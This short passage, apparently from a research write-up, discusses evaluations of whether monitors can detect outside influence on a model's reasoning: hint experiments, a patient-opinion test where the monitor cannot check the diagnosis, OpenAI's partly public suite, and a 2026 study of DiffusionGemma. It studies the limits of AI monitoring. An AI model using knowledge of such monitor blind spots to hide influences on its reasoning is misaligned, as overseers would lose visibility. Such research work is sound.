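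The hint experiment could use hints that point to right answers as well as wrong ones. The evaluation with the patient's opinion already covers only the right-answer case. The opinion is always right, so the monitor can't detect its influence by checking the diagnosis.

Outside researchers can run such tests on only part of OpenAI's suite. OpenAI released that part along with code for the metric, but left out evaluations that use private or restricted data. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) used the public part, which has only one outcome-property dataset. The model didn't misbehave on that dataset, so a monitor had no misbehaviour to detect.
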